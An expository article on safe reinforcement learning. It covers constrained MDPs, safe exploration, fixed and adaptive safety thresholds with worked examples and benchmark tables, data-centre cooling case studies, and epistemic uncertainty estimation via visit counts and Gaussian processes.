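# Relaxing Fixed Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning Where the Learned Model Is Reliable

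## Reinforcement learning under safety constraints: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program tries something, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Engineers use it to train robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. In some settings an error can break a machine or hurt somebody, so the field of safe reinforcement learning studies how a program can improve its score while respecting a safety constraint. Engineers usually fix that constraint in advance and make it strict enough to cover the worst case, which reduces performance even in situations the program has already learned well. In one line of research, the program therefore learns a model of its surroundings, keeps track of where that model is reliable, and works under a looser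 constraint only there.

The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward* along with a new state. For a self-driving car the state might be the position and speed of the car and of everything near it, the action a pressure on the brake or accelerator, and the reward the distance covered. A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The standard mathematical description of all this is the *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The agent does not know P at the outset.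 It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over chance, and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Model-free algorithms adjust the policy directly from rewards, without estimating P. A model-based algorithm also fits a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and can test actions in the model before the agent takes them in the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) points out that engineers often know which states count as accidents (a car on the wrong side of the road, a spike in a patient's blood glucose), but a model-free algorithm typically cannot use that knowledge and must have some accidents before it learns to avoid them. An agent with a model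 can foresee them. However, long forecasts are less accurate than short ones, because each prediction becomes the input to the next and errors compound.

### Two ways to write a constraint

One of the most popular ways to add safety to this picture, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a second score, the cost c(s, a), which measures harm at each step, and a cost budget d. The problem becomes

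maximise R(π) subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Constraining expected total cost is appealing partly because this cost has the same form as expected total reward. The same mathematical tools therefore work on both, and many algorithms subtract the cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the reward.

The other usual form is a *state constraint*. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, write it as

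h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here x is the state, in the notation of control engineering, and h is a function that is positive exactly in the states the agent must not enter. For a drone that must stay at least two metres from a wall, h(x) could be 2 minus the distance in metres.

A budget limits an average, so it permits a car to scrape the kerb on one trip in a hundred, or even crash on one in a million, if the other trips keep the mean below d. A state constraint forbids every one of those trips. But it keeps no running total, so an agent may stay a centimetre inside the limit indefinitely. A budget can forbid this, because if every minute with a hot motor adds a little wear, the sum eventually passes d even though no single minute was out of bounds.

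Part of this difference depends only on how the state is defined. Wachi and colleagues show that a cap on the total cost of a run becomes a step-by-step constraint once the state includes the remaining budget. The budget starts at d, each step's cost is subtracted from it (with a rescaling for the discount γ), and the next cost must never exceed what is left. The difference between a constraint that holds on average and one that holds with certainty is harder to remove. Wachi and colleagues observe that formulations requiring safety with probability one usually achieve greater safety and earn less reward.

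A chance constraint is a middle way, requiring the agent to stay out of unsafe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that many requirements in robotics naturally take this form, and that it is not equivalent to a budget on expected cost. A budget of δ on the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states guarantees the chance constraint, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed that expected number. However, meeting the chance constraint does not guarantee meeting the budget. For example, a robot that gets stuck in a forbidden area for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred has a 1% probability of a violation, which satisfies the chance constraint for δ = 0.01, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, fifty times the budget.

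### Safe at the end, or safe all along

An agent whose final policy meets the safety constraint may have violated it thousands of times during training. *Safe exploration* requires the agent to meet the constraint during training as well. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write this requirement as C(πₙ) ≤ d for every training episode n, where πₙ is the agent's policy in that episode. They accept low reward during learning as long as the constraint is met.

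Much of the best-known work does not meet this demand. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no theoretical safety guarantee, during or after training, for several widely used algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for problems with a cost budget. As late as November 2026, Mestres and colleagues wrote that methods of this family generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. At each update, their own algorithm changes the policy in the direction closest to the one that improves reward fastest, subject to a condition that keeps the constraint satisfied. They prove that, from a safe starting policy, any violation stays small with high probability. The bound consists of the bias in the algorithm's estimates plus a sampling error that vanishes as the number of trial runs grows. Policies trained this way in simulation worked on a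 humanoid robot and a small drone, although the experiments did not satisfy all the assumptions of the proofs.

Whether an application needs safe exploration depends on where the training happens. A crash in a simulator harms nobody. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone relax the constraints in an initial training phase, so that the agent can explore more freely, and enforce all of them at deployment. This makes sense when the training phase is harmless, but it doesn't help a car that has to learn on the road. Yang and colleagues argue that robots and cars will often have to learn in the real world, because accurate simulators of complex physical systems are rare, and even an agent already trained in simulation faces uncertainty once it leaves the region it knows to be safe.

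### States that are already lost

Thomas and colleagues call a state *irrecoverable* if it does not itself violate the safety constraint but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a violation. They give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Luo and Ma describe irrecoverable states as a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning.

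*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) divides all states into unsafe, irrecoverable and indefinitely safe. Engineers can choose the unsafe states in advance, but the other two sets also depend on the system's dynamics, so engineers cannot list the irrecoverable states without knowing those dynamics. The paper's example is a car at high speed on a slippery surface. For illustration, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road needs 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. On ice, where it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres. At that speed, a car 50 metres from an obstacle is therefore safe on the dry road but irrecoverable on the ice, even though its position, speed and value of h are the same.

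A *safe set*, the collection of states or actions that an agent can certify as safe, must be one the agent can stay inside. Yang and colleagues define such a set, which they call a "feasible zone", for an agent with an imperfect model. For each state and action, the model predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. A collection of state–action pairs is a feasible zone if all its states satisfy the constraint and every possible next state is also in the collection, with an allowed action available there. This protects the agent only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that the true next state is always among the predicted ones. Smaller sets of predictions meet the condition more easily, so a less uncertain model gives a larger safe set under the same constraint.

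Thomas and colleagues assume that once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, a violation follows within some fixed number of steps. For a car, the relevant time is roughly how long it takes to stop. If the assumption holds, the agent needs only an accurate short forecast, which helps because long forecasts quickly become inaccurate.

### Raising the limit or removing the margin

Suppose now that the car does not know what road it is on. Its data are consistent with any braking rate from 2 to 8 metres per second squared, so at 20 metres per second it has to allow 100 metres to stop. The road it is actually on, with a rate of 7, requires only 29. The other 71 metres are a *safety margin*, extra distance the car keeps because it is uncertain about the braking rate. A few gentle tests of the brakes might narrow the range to between 6.5 and 7.5, and then 31 metres would be enough. The car may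 then come much closer to an obstacle before it brakes, but the *safety limit*, that it must not hit anything, has not changed.

The alternative is to change the limit itself, by increasing d or by tolerating a slightly positive h. Inside an algorithm the two changes can be hard to tell apart. Many methods apply some version of the test

predicted cost + margin for uncertainty ≤ limit,

and the agent gains the same freedom whether the margin falls by one unit or the limit rises by one. For whoever bears the harm, they are very different. A higher limit means accepting more harm. A smaller margin means accepting no more than before, provided that the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is right, and nearly everything turns on that proviso.

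Some researchers adjust the limit. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address cases where designers cannot say before training which constraint levels are appropriate. Their method searches for the policy and the constraint levels together, with a penalty in the objective for relaxing a constraint. Sootla and colleagues, in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), make a milder change. They start training with a very strict limit and loosen it step by step to the value the designers intended.

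Most methods that depend on a learned model keep the limit fixed and adjust the margin. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, tighten the safety constraints to account for uncertainty about the disturbances acting on a system, then reduce the tightening as measurements accumulate. Wendl and colleagues keep the budget d the same in every episode and add a penalty to the predicted cost, proportional to the model's *epistemic uncertainty* (the part that comes from lack of data). The penalty shrinks as the agent learns. Yang and colleagues likewise keep h fixed while the feasible zone grows.

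In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac and colleagues compute a safe set from an estimate of how far off the model may be. If that estimate is too small, the agent may be unable to stay inside the set, and every guarantee that depends on it can fail. They conclude that an agent has to be safe in order to learn on a real system, and has to learn how that system behaves before we can put much trust in its safety guarantees.

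### Early versions of the idea

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) is a precise early attempt to make an agent's freedom to act depend on what it knows. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly again after it is wrecked in a crash. People learning a skill do not rely on this assumption. A novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if he cuts the power, and a skier avoids a valley with no lift out.

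Moldovan and Abbeel define an exploration policy as safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, it can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. That probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. The agent must also rely on a single return plan for all the dynamics it considers possible. If the route back is through the upper passage in one possible world and the lower passage in another, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in, the trip is unsafe even though a route back exists in both.

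Deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so exact solutions are impractical for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The agent plans with its average estimate of the transition probabilities, and each action incurs a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about where it leads. This penalty acts as a safety margin, and in their terrain experiments it was about twice as large as it needed to be.

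One experiment tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars mapped from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The experiment measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy of the height map) |
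|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover came last because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned at the 98% level using the average estimate, without the penalty for uncertainty, did just as badly. This is good evidence, though from only one stretch of simulated terrain, that the agent has to take account of how sure its estimate of the dynamics is. The large gain between 98% and 70% came from loosening the limit, which meant accepting a greater risk of never getting home. Margin removal appears instead in Moldovan and Abbeel's simpler experiments on a grid of squares of different heights. In a shorter workshop paper of the same title, they remark that a move the agent at first considers unsafe may become safe once it knows more of the map. The terrain is the same, but the agent has found a way back up. Turchetta and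 colleagues kept a similar requirement of return in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), using less computation, for an agent that starts from a few states it knows to be safe and works cautiously outwards.

In the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discussed safe exploration. It noted that practitioners often rely on hard-coded rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it is too near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. One alternative it listed was *bounded exploration*. If part of the state space is safe, meaning that the agent can recover from even the worst action there or that the harm is bounded, the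 agent can explore freely within it. For example, a quadcopter can explore when it is high enough above the ground that a person or another policy has time to rescue it. An agent with a model can also predict whether an action would take it out of the safe region.

A related proposal, trusted policy oversight, lets the agent explore only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. For example, an agent flying an aircraft may dive towards the ground as long as it can still pull out in time. Researchers now usually call the trusted policy a backup or *fallback policy*. Amodei and colleagues also suggested that agents learn about dangers in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world.

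The condition about the worst action is essential to bounded exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that a list of permitted states is not always sufficient, because a safe policy and an unsafe one can use the same state and action and differ only in how often they do so. Crossing a weak bridge once may be an acceptable risk even if crossing it every day is not. Any check that extrapolates with a learned model also inherits the model's errors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses this problem separately, under distributional change, and warns that a safety check that depends on a trained system may fail silently when the system meets data sufficiently unlike its training data.

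## What fixed thresholds cost, and thresholds that adjust during training

In a safety check that relies on a learned model, the model predicts a cost or a probability of failure, and the agent rejects any action or plan whose prediction exceeds a *threshold*. The threshold is a setting inside the algorithm, distinct from the safety limit, which is what people require of the agent in the world. Because the model's predictions are often wrong, the two may need different values. Suppose a designer will accept 2 collisions per run. If the model predicts only half the collisions that happen, the threshold should be 1, and if it predicts twice as many, the threshold should be 4. The model also changes as it learns, so a threshold that suits it in the first week of training may be wrong by the third.

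### Choosing one number in advance

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) includes a small experiment that shows how the threshold affects behaviour. A neural network called a *safety critic* estimates the probability of a later failure for each state and action. The agent considers only actions whose estimate is below a threshold ε, and if there are none it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The agent controls a simulated spider whose movements are partly random, and it has to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, either by a narrow bridge between them or by a longer path around them. It took the longer path with ε = 0.05 and the bridge with ε = 0.2, and both results held over repeated trials.

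The spider crossed the bridge at 0.2 because the designers raised the limit and accepted a greater chance of a fall, not because it knew more about the bridge than at 0.05. Somebody has to choose the number, and trial and error on the real task would cause the failures that the threshold should prevent. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tune ε in a practice environment where failures do no harm, then carry the critic over to a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster, about a third as often as a robot without the critic. On a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the agent dropped the cube less often than any of the alternatives, but an unconstrained agent turned it better.

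A threshold that suits one task can also be useless on another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost threshold of 20 to six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with both rewards and costs. Three of the four methods tested earned more than 23 points on a task of reaching a goal, but none earned more than 3 on the tasks of pushing an object and pressing a button. Researchers usually avoid this problem by giving each task its own threshold, but to do so they must already know roughly how hard the task is.

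### How strictness can delay safety

A strict threshold reduces the agent's reward and also affects what it can learn. The car in the earlier braking example could reduce its safety margin because it first tested its brakes. If a threshold had ruled out those tests, the car would have permanently kept the 71 unnecessary metres of margin. In general, an agent that overestimates the danger of an action will not take it, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

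Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can make an agent less safe as well as less capable. Their method, D-ATACOM, is for robots whose mechanics engineers know fairly well but whose safety constraints the robot has to learn. A network estimates how much constraint violation lies ahead of each state, as a range of possible totals with probabilities attached. The robot then applies the test

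CVaR(s) ≤ δ,

where CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst outcomes in that range (the worst tenth, for instance), and δ is the threshold. In principle δ should be zero. In practice the network's estimates are always slightly above zero, so no state would pass.

Günster and colleagues compared several fixed values of δ in simulated air hockey, where a robot arm with three joints has to hit a puck into a goal without touching the sides of the table. The arm explored freely with a high δ but violated the constraints more. With a low δ, it improved slowly and also took longer to become safe, because it explored too little of the table to learn where the constraints were.

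The alternative is to adjust δ after every episode. The designer sets a budget for the discounted total of violations, and the algorithm lowers δ if the episode went over the budget and raises it if the episode stayed under. In air hockey, δ began high, which encouraged exploration, then settled at a lower value that matched the budget. This balanced learning speed and violations better than the fixed values.

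The designer still has to choose the budget, and a bad choice can stop the agent from doing its task. In another task, a cart has to carry an upright pole to a target. The agent could not meet budgets of 0.1 or 5, so δ fell towards zero and the cart balanced the pole without moving. Günster and colleagues used a budget of 40 for their main results. A rival method, which penalises violations in the objective and has no explicit threshold, lost much less performance when its budget was too low. Günster and colleagues say that the motionless cart may be preferable where safety is critical, and the penalty where partial compliance is enough. A budget is at least easier to think about than δ, which refers to a network's output, because people can count violations.

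### An earlier rule based on the agent's record

A threshold that moves with the agent's record appeared four years earlier, when Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure on purpose. The designer sets a limit χ on the probability of failure in an episode. Before each new batch of episodes, the algorithm computes the threshold for single actions as

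ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where V is the share of episodes in the previous batch that ended in failure and γ is the discount factor. For example, let χ be 3% and γ be 0.99. If 1% of the last batch failed, ε is 0.0002, and if none failed, it rises to 0.0003. If more than 3% failed, ε is negative and no probability can be below it. The agent then draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

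Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested different values of χ on simulated tasks such as pushing a block without toppling it. With a stricter limit, the agent failed less often but its reward grew more slowly. The agent failed quite a few times even with χ set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate at the start of training. Average failures fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. Some failures were unavoidable in this set-up because the agent learned about safety only from a signal it received when it failed.

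They also prove that if the limit χ shrinks over time in proportion to 1/√t, the total number of failures after T steps grows no faster than √T, so four times as much training at most doubles the bound. This schedule starts loose and becomes strict, the reverse of the one from Sootla and colleagues in the previous section. A loose start gives the agent its data early, but most of the failures also happen early, which is tolerable in a simulator and may not be on a road.

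### SPOWL: a threshold taken from the agent's own policy

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of fixed and moving thresholds for an agent that plans with a learned dynamics model. The agent, SPOWL, predicts the reward and cost of many short action sequences and discards those whose predicted cost is too high. The predicted cost combines the cost of the next three steps with a learned estimate of all the cost that will follow.

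They first ran this kind of planner with fixed thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25. At the low values the agent hardly explored, and its reward stagnated. Violations rose steeply with the threshold, exponentially by their description. Part of the problem was that the estimate of later cost kept changing. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the estimate is high and nearly every plan exceeds the threshold. Reward began to rise only when the estimates fell below the threshold, which took longer when the threshold was lower.

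Without the estimate of later cost, the planner learned faster, partly because its early predictions were too optimistic, but it could not account for danger more than three steps ahead. A threshold of 1 for every three steps still permits about 70 violations in an episode of 200 steps. Latyshev and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01, but those low enough to keep the agent safe took away much of its reward.

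SPOWL replaces the fixed number with a comparison. Besides the planner, the agent has a *safe policy*, which it trains to earn reward at very low cost. At each step the following happens:

1. The planner generates some action sequences by following the safe policy in the model, and others by random sampling.
2. It predicts the total reward and total cost of every sequence.
3. It sets the cost threshold to the average over the N sequences from the safe policy, dᶜ = (1/N) Σ J_c(τᵢ), where J_c(τᵢ) is the predicted cost of sequence τᵢ. It sets a reward threshold in the same way.
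4. It keeps the sequences that cost no more than the one average and earn no less than the other. If there are none, it falls back on the safe policy's sequences.
5. It repeats the search around the best sequences, and then compares the first action of the resulting plan with the action the safe policy would take. The agent carries out the planned action only if its estimated long-run reward is at least as high and its estimated long-run cost is no higher.

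For instance, if the safe policy's sequences have predicted costs of 2, 4 and 6, the threshold is 4. Once training has lowered those costs to 0, 1 and 2, the threshold is 1. The planner can be used from the start of training, when every cost estimate is high, because a plan only has to be as safe as what the policy would have done. In the experiments, more than 60% of the agent's actions came from plans.

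This also means that a policy that behaves unsafely produces a loose threshold, so the comparison alone does not make the agent safe in absolute terms. That depends on training the safe policy, whose estimated long-run cost should not exceed a fixed limit of 0.1. The policy can exceed this limit early on, but it incurs a penalty that grows as training continues. SPOWL therefore still contains a fixed limit, but the agent can approach it gradually, and the planner does not have to meet it from the first step.

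Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with several other agents on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. TD-MPC2, the planner on which they built SPOWL, ignores cost. SafeDreamer is another model-based agent, designed for almost no violations. PPO-Lagrangian is a model-free method that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, and they ran it with a budget of 2 and again with 25. Each cell gives reward, then cost, per episode after 5 million training steps.

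| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 (no constraint) | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goal (level 1) | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 |
| Point robot, reach goal (level 2) | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 |
| Point robot, push object | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 |
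| Point robot, press button | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 |
| Car, reach goal | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 |
| Doggo (four-legged), reach goal | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 |
| Ant (four-legged), reach goal | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 |

SPOWL cut the unconstrained agent's cost by about 95% or more on every task, but the loss in reward varied widely. It kept 98% of TD-MPC2's reward on the easier goal task for the point robot, but only 30% on the button task.

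The two PPO-Lagrangian columns show that a stricter cost budget achieves little by itself. The agent with a budget of 2 never earned more reward than the agent with a budget of 25, and its cost was higher on three of the seven tasks, though results varied so much between runs that those three differences may be due to chance. It met its budget only on the Doggo and Ant tasks, where it earned almost no reward. SafeDreamer was safer than SPOWL on five tasks but earned far less reward on all seven. It may be at some disadvantage here because its published successes are on tasks with camera images, and this comparison used other sensor readings. It could not start collecting data on the Ant task because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps, and the Ant's episodes can end sooner.

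On the pushing task, SPOWL earned a reward of 18.7 at a cost of 1.8, far below the uniform threshold of 20 at which other methods collapsed. Unless the two papers used quite different versions of the task, the strict limit did not by itself make pushing impossible, and the methods that collapsed had not found a safe way to do it.

These figures all describe the agent at the end of training. Over the whole of training, Latyshev and colleagues report that SPOWL's average cost per step on the easier goal task was 0.0133. That is about 66,500 units of cost over 5 million steps, against about 257,500 for TD-MPC2. SafeDreamer accumulated less cost in training than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks. Latyshev and colleagues say SPOWL's most notable limitation is that it may violate safety constraints early in training, before good policies emerge. The rule for adjusting the threshold may contribute,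 since the threshold is loosest when the policy is worst. SPOWL therefore does not achieve safe exploration in the sense of the previous section, and an agent that has to learn on a real machine could not use it as it stands. Günster and colleagues say that D-ATACOM also remains hard to train directly on real robots, because a robot has to visit unsafe states before the network can learn to recognise them.

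Two methods from 2026 adjust the threshold while the agent is operating. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a limit for each step from the remaining budget and time. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tightens the threshold when the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt.

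### Cooling Google's data centres

Engineers outside the laboratory face the same choice and tend to start with narrow limits. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions it has little confidence in and chooses the one that saves the most energy within its safety constraints. A local controller then checks that choice against its own constraints, and operators can take over at any time.

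Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have had, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency compared with the period before AI control rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They credit the gain to more data, and they still planned to widen the operating bounds once the technology had matured. The weather may also have helped, since one operator said the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water. The rise is therefore not evidence for the value of loosening a constraint. If anything, it suggests that some of the savings that seem lost to a narrow range at first are actually lost to a poor model, and that an agent can recover them without wider bounds.

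There seems to be no public account of whether Google later widened the bounds. In the best-documented follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with the equipment maker Trane to adapt a similar algorithm for a university campus and a commercial complex. For three months at each site, control of the cooling alternated daily between their agent and the usual rule-based controller. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This comparison is more reliable than one with a historical baseline because both controllers operated under much the same weather and demand.

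The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings such as water temperature. Facility managers had never had to write down their requirements so exactly, and the resulting constraints were often too strict. Sometimes the agent rejected every available action. At other times the engineers noticed that the ordinary controller was taking actions that the agent would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. Each time, they worked out with Trane which constraints were at fault and relaxed them by hand. The evidence for relaxing them came from people who understood the plant, and the agent's model had no part in the decision.

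Strict control also left the project short of varied data. The records from the rule-based controller covered months of operation, but the controller had used many of the same settings throughout. Networks trained on those records learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the other readings, which made them useless for choosing an action. Among other remedies, Luo and colleagues discarded the old records and trained only on data from the agent's own, more varied operation, which left them with about a tenth as much data. They could not measure how much each remedy helped, because testing them one by one would have taken too long.

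Later work has not settled how much such systems save in general. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted Google's 2016 claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. The same paper cites a well-documented case in which a planner using a predictive model cut cooling costs at Google's data centres by 17.9%, and a 2025 case in which reinforcement learning produced savings of 14–21% in a working data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not indicate what another operator can expect. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments has lagged behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

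### Predicted cost is not knowledge

No single threshold suits the whole of training, and SPOWL, D-ATACOM and Conservative Safety Critics solve this problem by adjusting the threshold as training proceeds. But none of them loosens a constraint because the agent has come to understand a situation. In SPOWL and in the air-hockey experiment, the threshold started high and came down as the agent improved, which is the opposite of giving an agent more freedom as it learns.

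A warehouse robot's model might predict a cost of 2 both for an aisle the robot has driven down ten thousand times and for one it has never entered. The first prediction rests on long experience and the second is a guess, but a threshold on predicted cost treats them the same way. SPOWL's comparison of the plan with the safe policy does not remove the problem, because the same model scores both. If the model underestimates the danger of the new aisle for both, the plan still passes. SPOWL makes a small allowance for uncertainty. Several networks predict the cost of each of the next three steps, and SPOWL uses the highest prediction for each step, but it uses the average for all later cost.

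Another weakness of D-ATACOM and Conservative Safety Critics is that each applies one threshold to every state and adjusts it according to how recent episodes went. The agent spends those episodes mostly in states it already knows, but if they go well, the threshold rises everywhere, including in states the agent has never seen. For example, a month of faultless driving on dry roads would also loosen the threshold for driving on ice.

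## Measuring where a learned model can be trusted

To loosen a constraint on dry roads and keep it tight on ice, an agent needs a measure of how wrong its model may be for every state and action. The size of past errors is not enough, because a model can predict badly for two different reasons.

Suppose a delivery robot has crossed loose gravel thousands of times and stops there anywhere from 1 to 3 metres after braking, depending on how the stones lie. It has never crossed wet steel, so its model cannot predict the stopping distance there, even though that distance would be almost the same every time. The scatter on gravel is *aleatoric* uncertainty, randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. The model's ignorance about steel is *epistemic* uncertainty, most of which a few test stops would remove. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that epistemic uncertainty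 can be a reason to gather information or restrict what the agent does, while aleatoric uncertainty can require cautious control even after more data is collected.

"Well understood" therefore means low epistemic uncertainty. Gravel can be well understood in this sense even though the robot cannot predict exactly where it will stop, so it still needs its 3 metres. Reducing epistemic uncertainty justifies removing only the part of a safety margin that covers that uncertainty.

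### Counting visits

The simplest way to measure whether a learned model can be trusted in a state is to count how often the agent has tried each action there. E3 and R-max, two algorithms from around 2000, assume a finite list of states and record these counts along with where each action led. Once the counts for a state reach a fixed number, the state becomes *known*, and the agent uses the observed frequencies as its transition probabilities. In an unknown state, E3 tries the action it has tried least often. R-max assumes that anything unknown leads to the highest possible reward, which draws the agent to explore it.

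By Hoeffding's inequality, after n tries the estimated probability of a particular outcome is wrong by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). An agent therefore needs 185 tries to be within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence, and 738 to be within 0.05. More tries improve the estimate but don't make the outcome less random, so the count measures only epistemic uncertainty.

A safety constraint needs the opposite of R-max's optimism. The agent can use the same count but assume that an unknown action leads to the worst outcome. However, positions and speeds vary continuously, so a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, and nearly every count is 0 or 1. The robot needs a way to apply what it learned in one state to nearby states.

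### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* does this with a *kernel*, a function that specifies how closely the outcomes at two inputs are related. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, learn a system's dynamics with the most common kernel, which for a single input x is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here s is the prior deviation, the typical size of the unknown function before any data, and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which outcomes stay similar. From the observed values y, the process computes a prediction μ and an epistemic uncertainty σ for every x:

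μ(x) = vᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − vᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹ v

The vector v contains the kernel values between x and each observed input, the matrix K contains the kernel values between each pair of observed inputs, I is the identity matrix, and τ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

Suppose x is how far a robot's speed is above its usual speed, f(x) is its sideways drift in centimetres, and the robot has made a single observation, a drift of 1 cm at x = 0. With s = 1, ℓ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the second formula becomes σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²)/1.01.

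| x | Uncertainty σ | Prediction μ | Bounds μ ± 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.87 | −0.08 to 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.99 to 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.13 | −1.85 to 2.12 |

If the drift must stay below 2, only the first two speeds have upper bounds within the limit. All four would be allowed if judged by the predictions alone, and x = 2 would look safest, because a Gaussian process's predictions return towards zero where there is no nearby data.

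A second observation, at x = 0.5, would cut σ at x = 1 from 0.80 to 0.34. A hundred observations at x = 0 would cut σ at that point to 0.01, but single measurements would still scatter by 0.1, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

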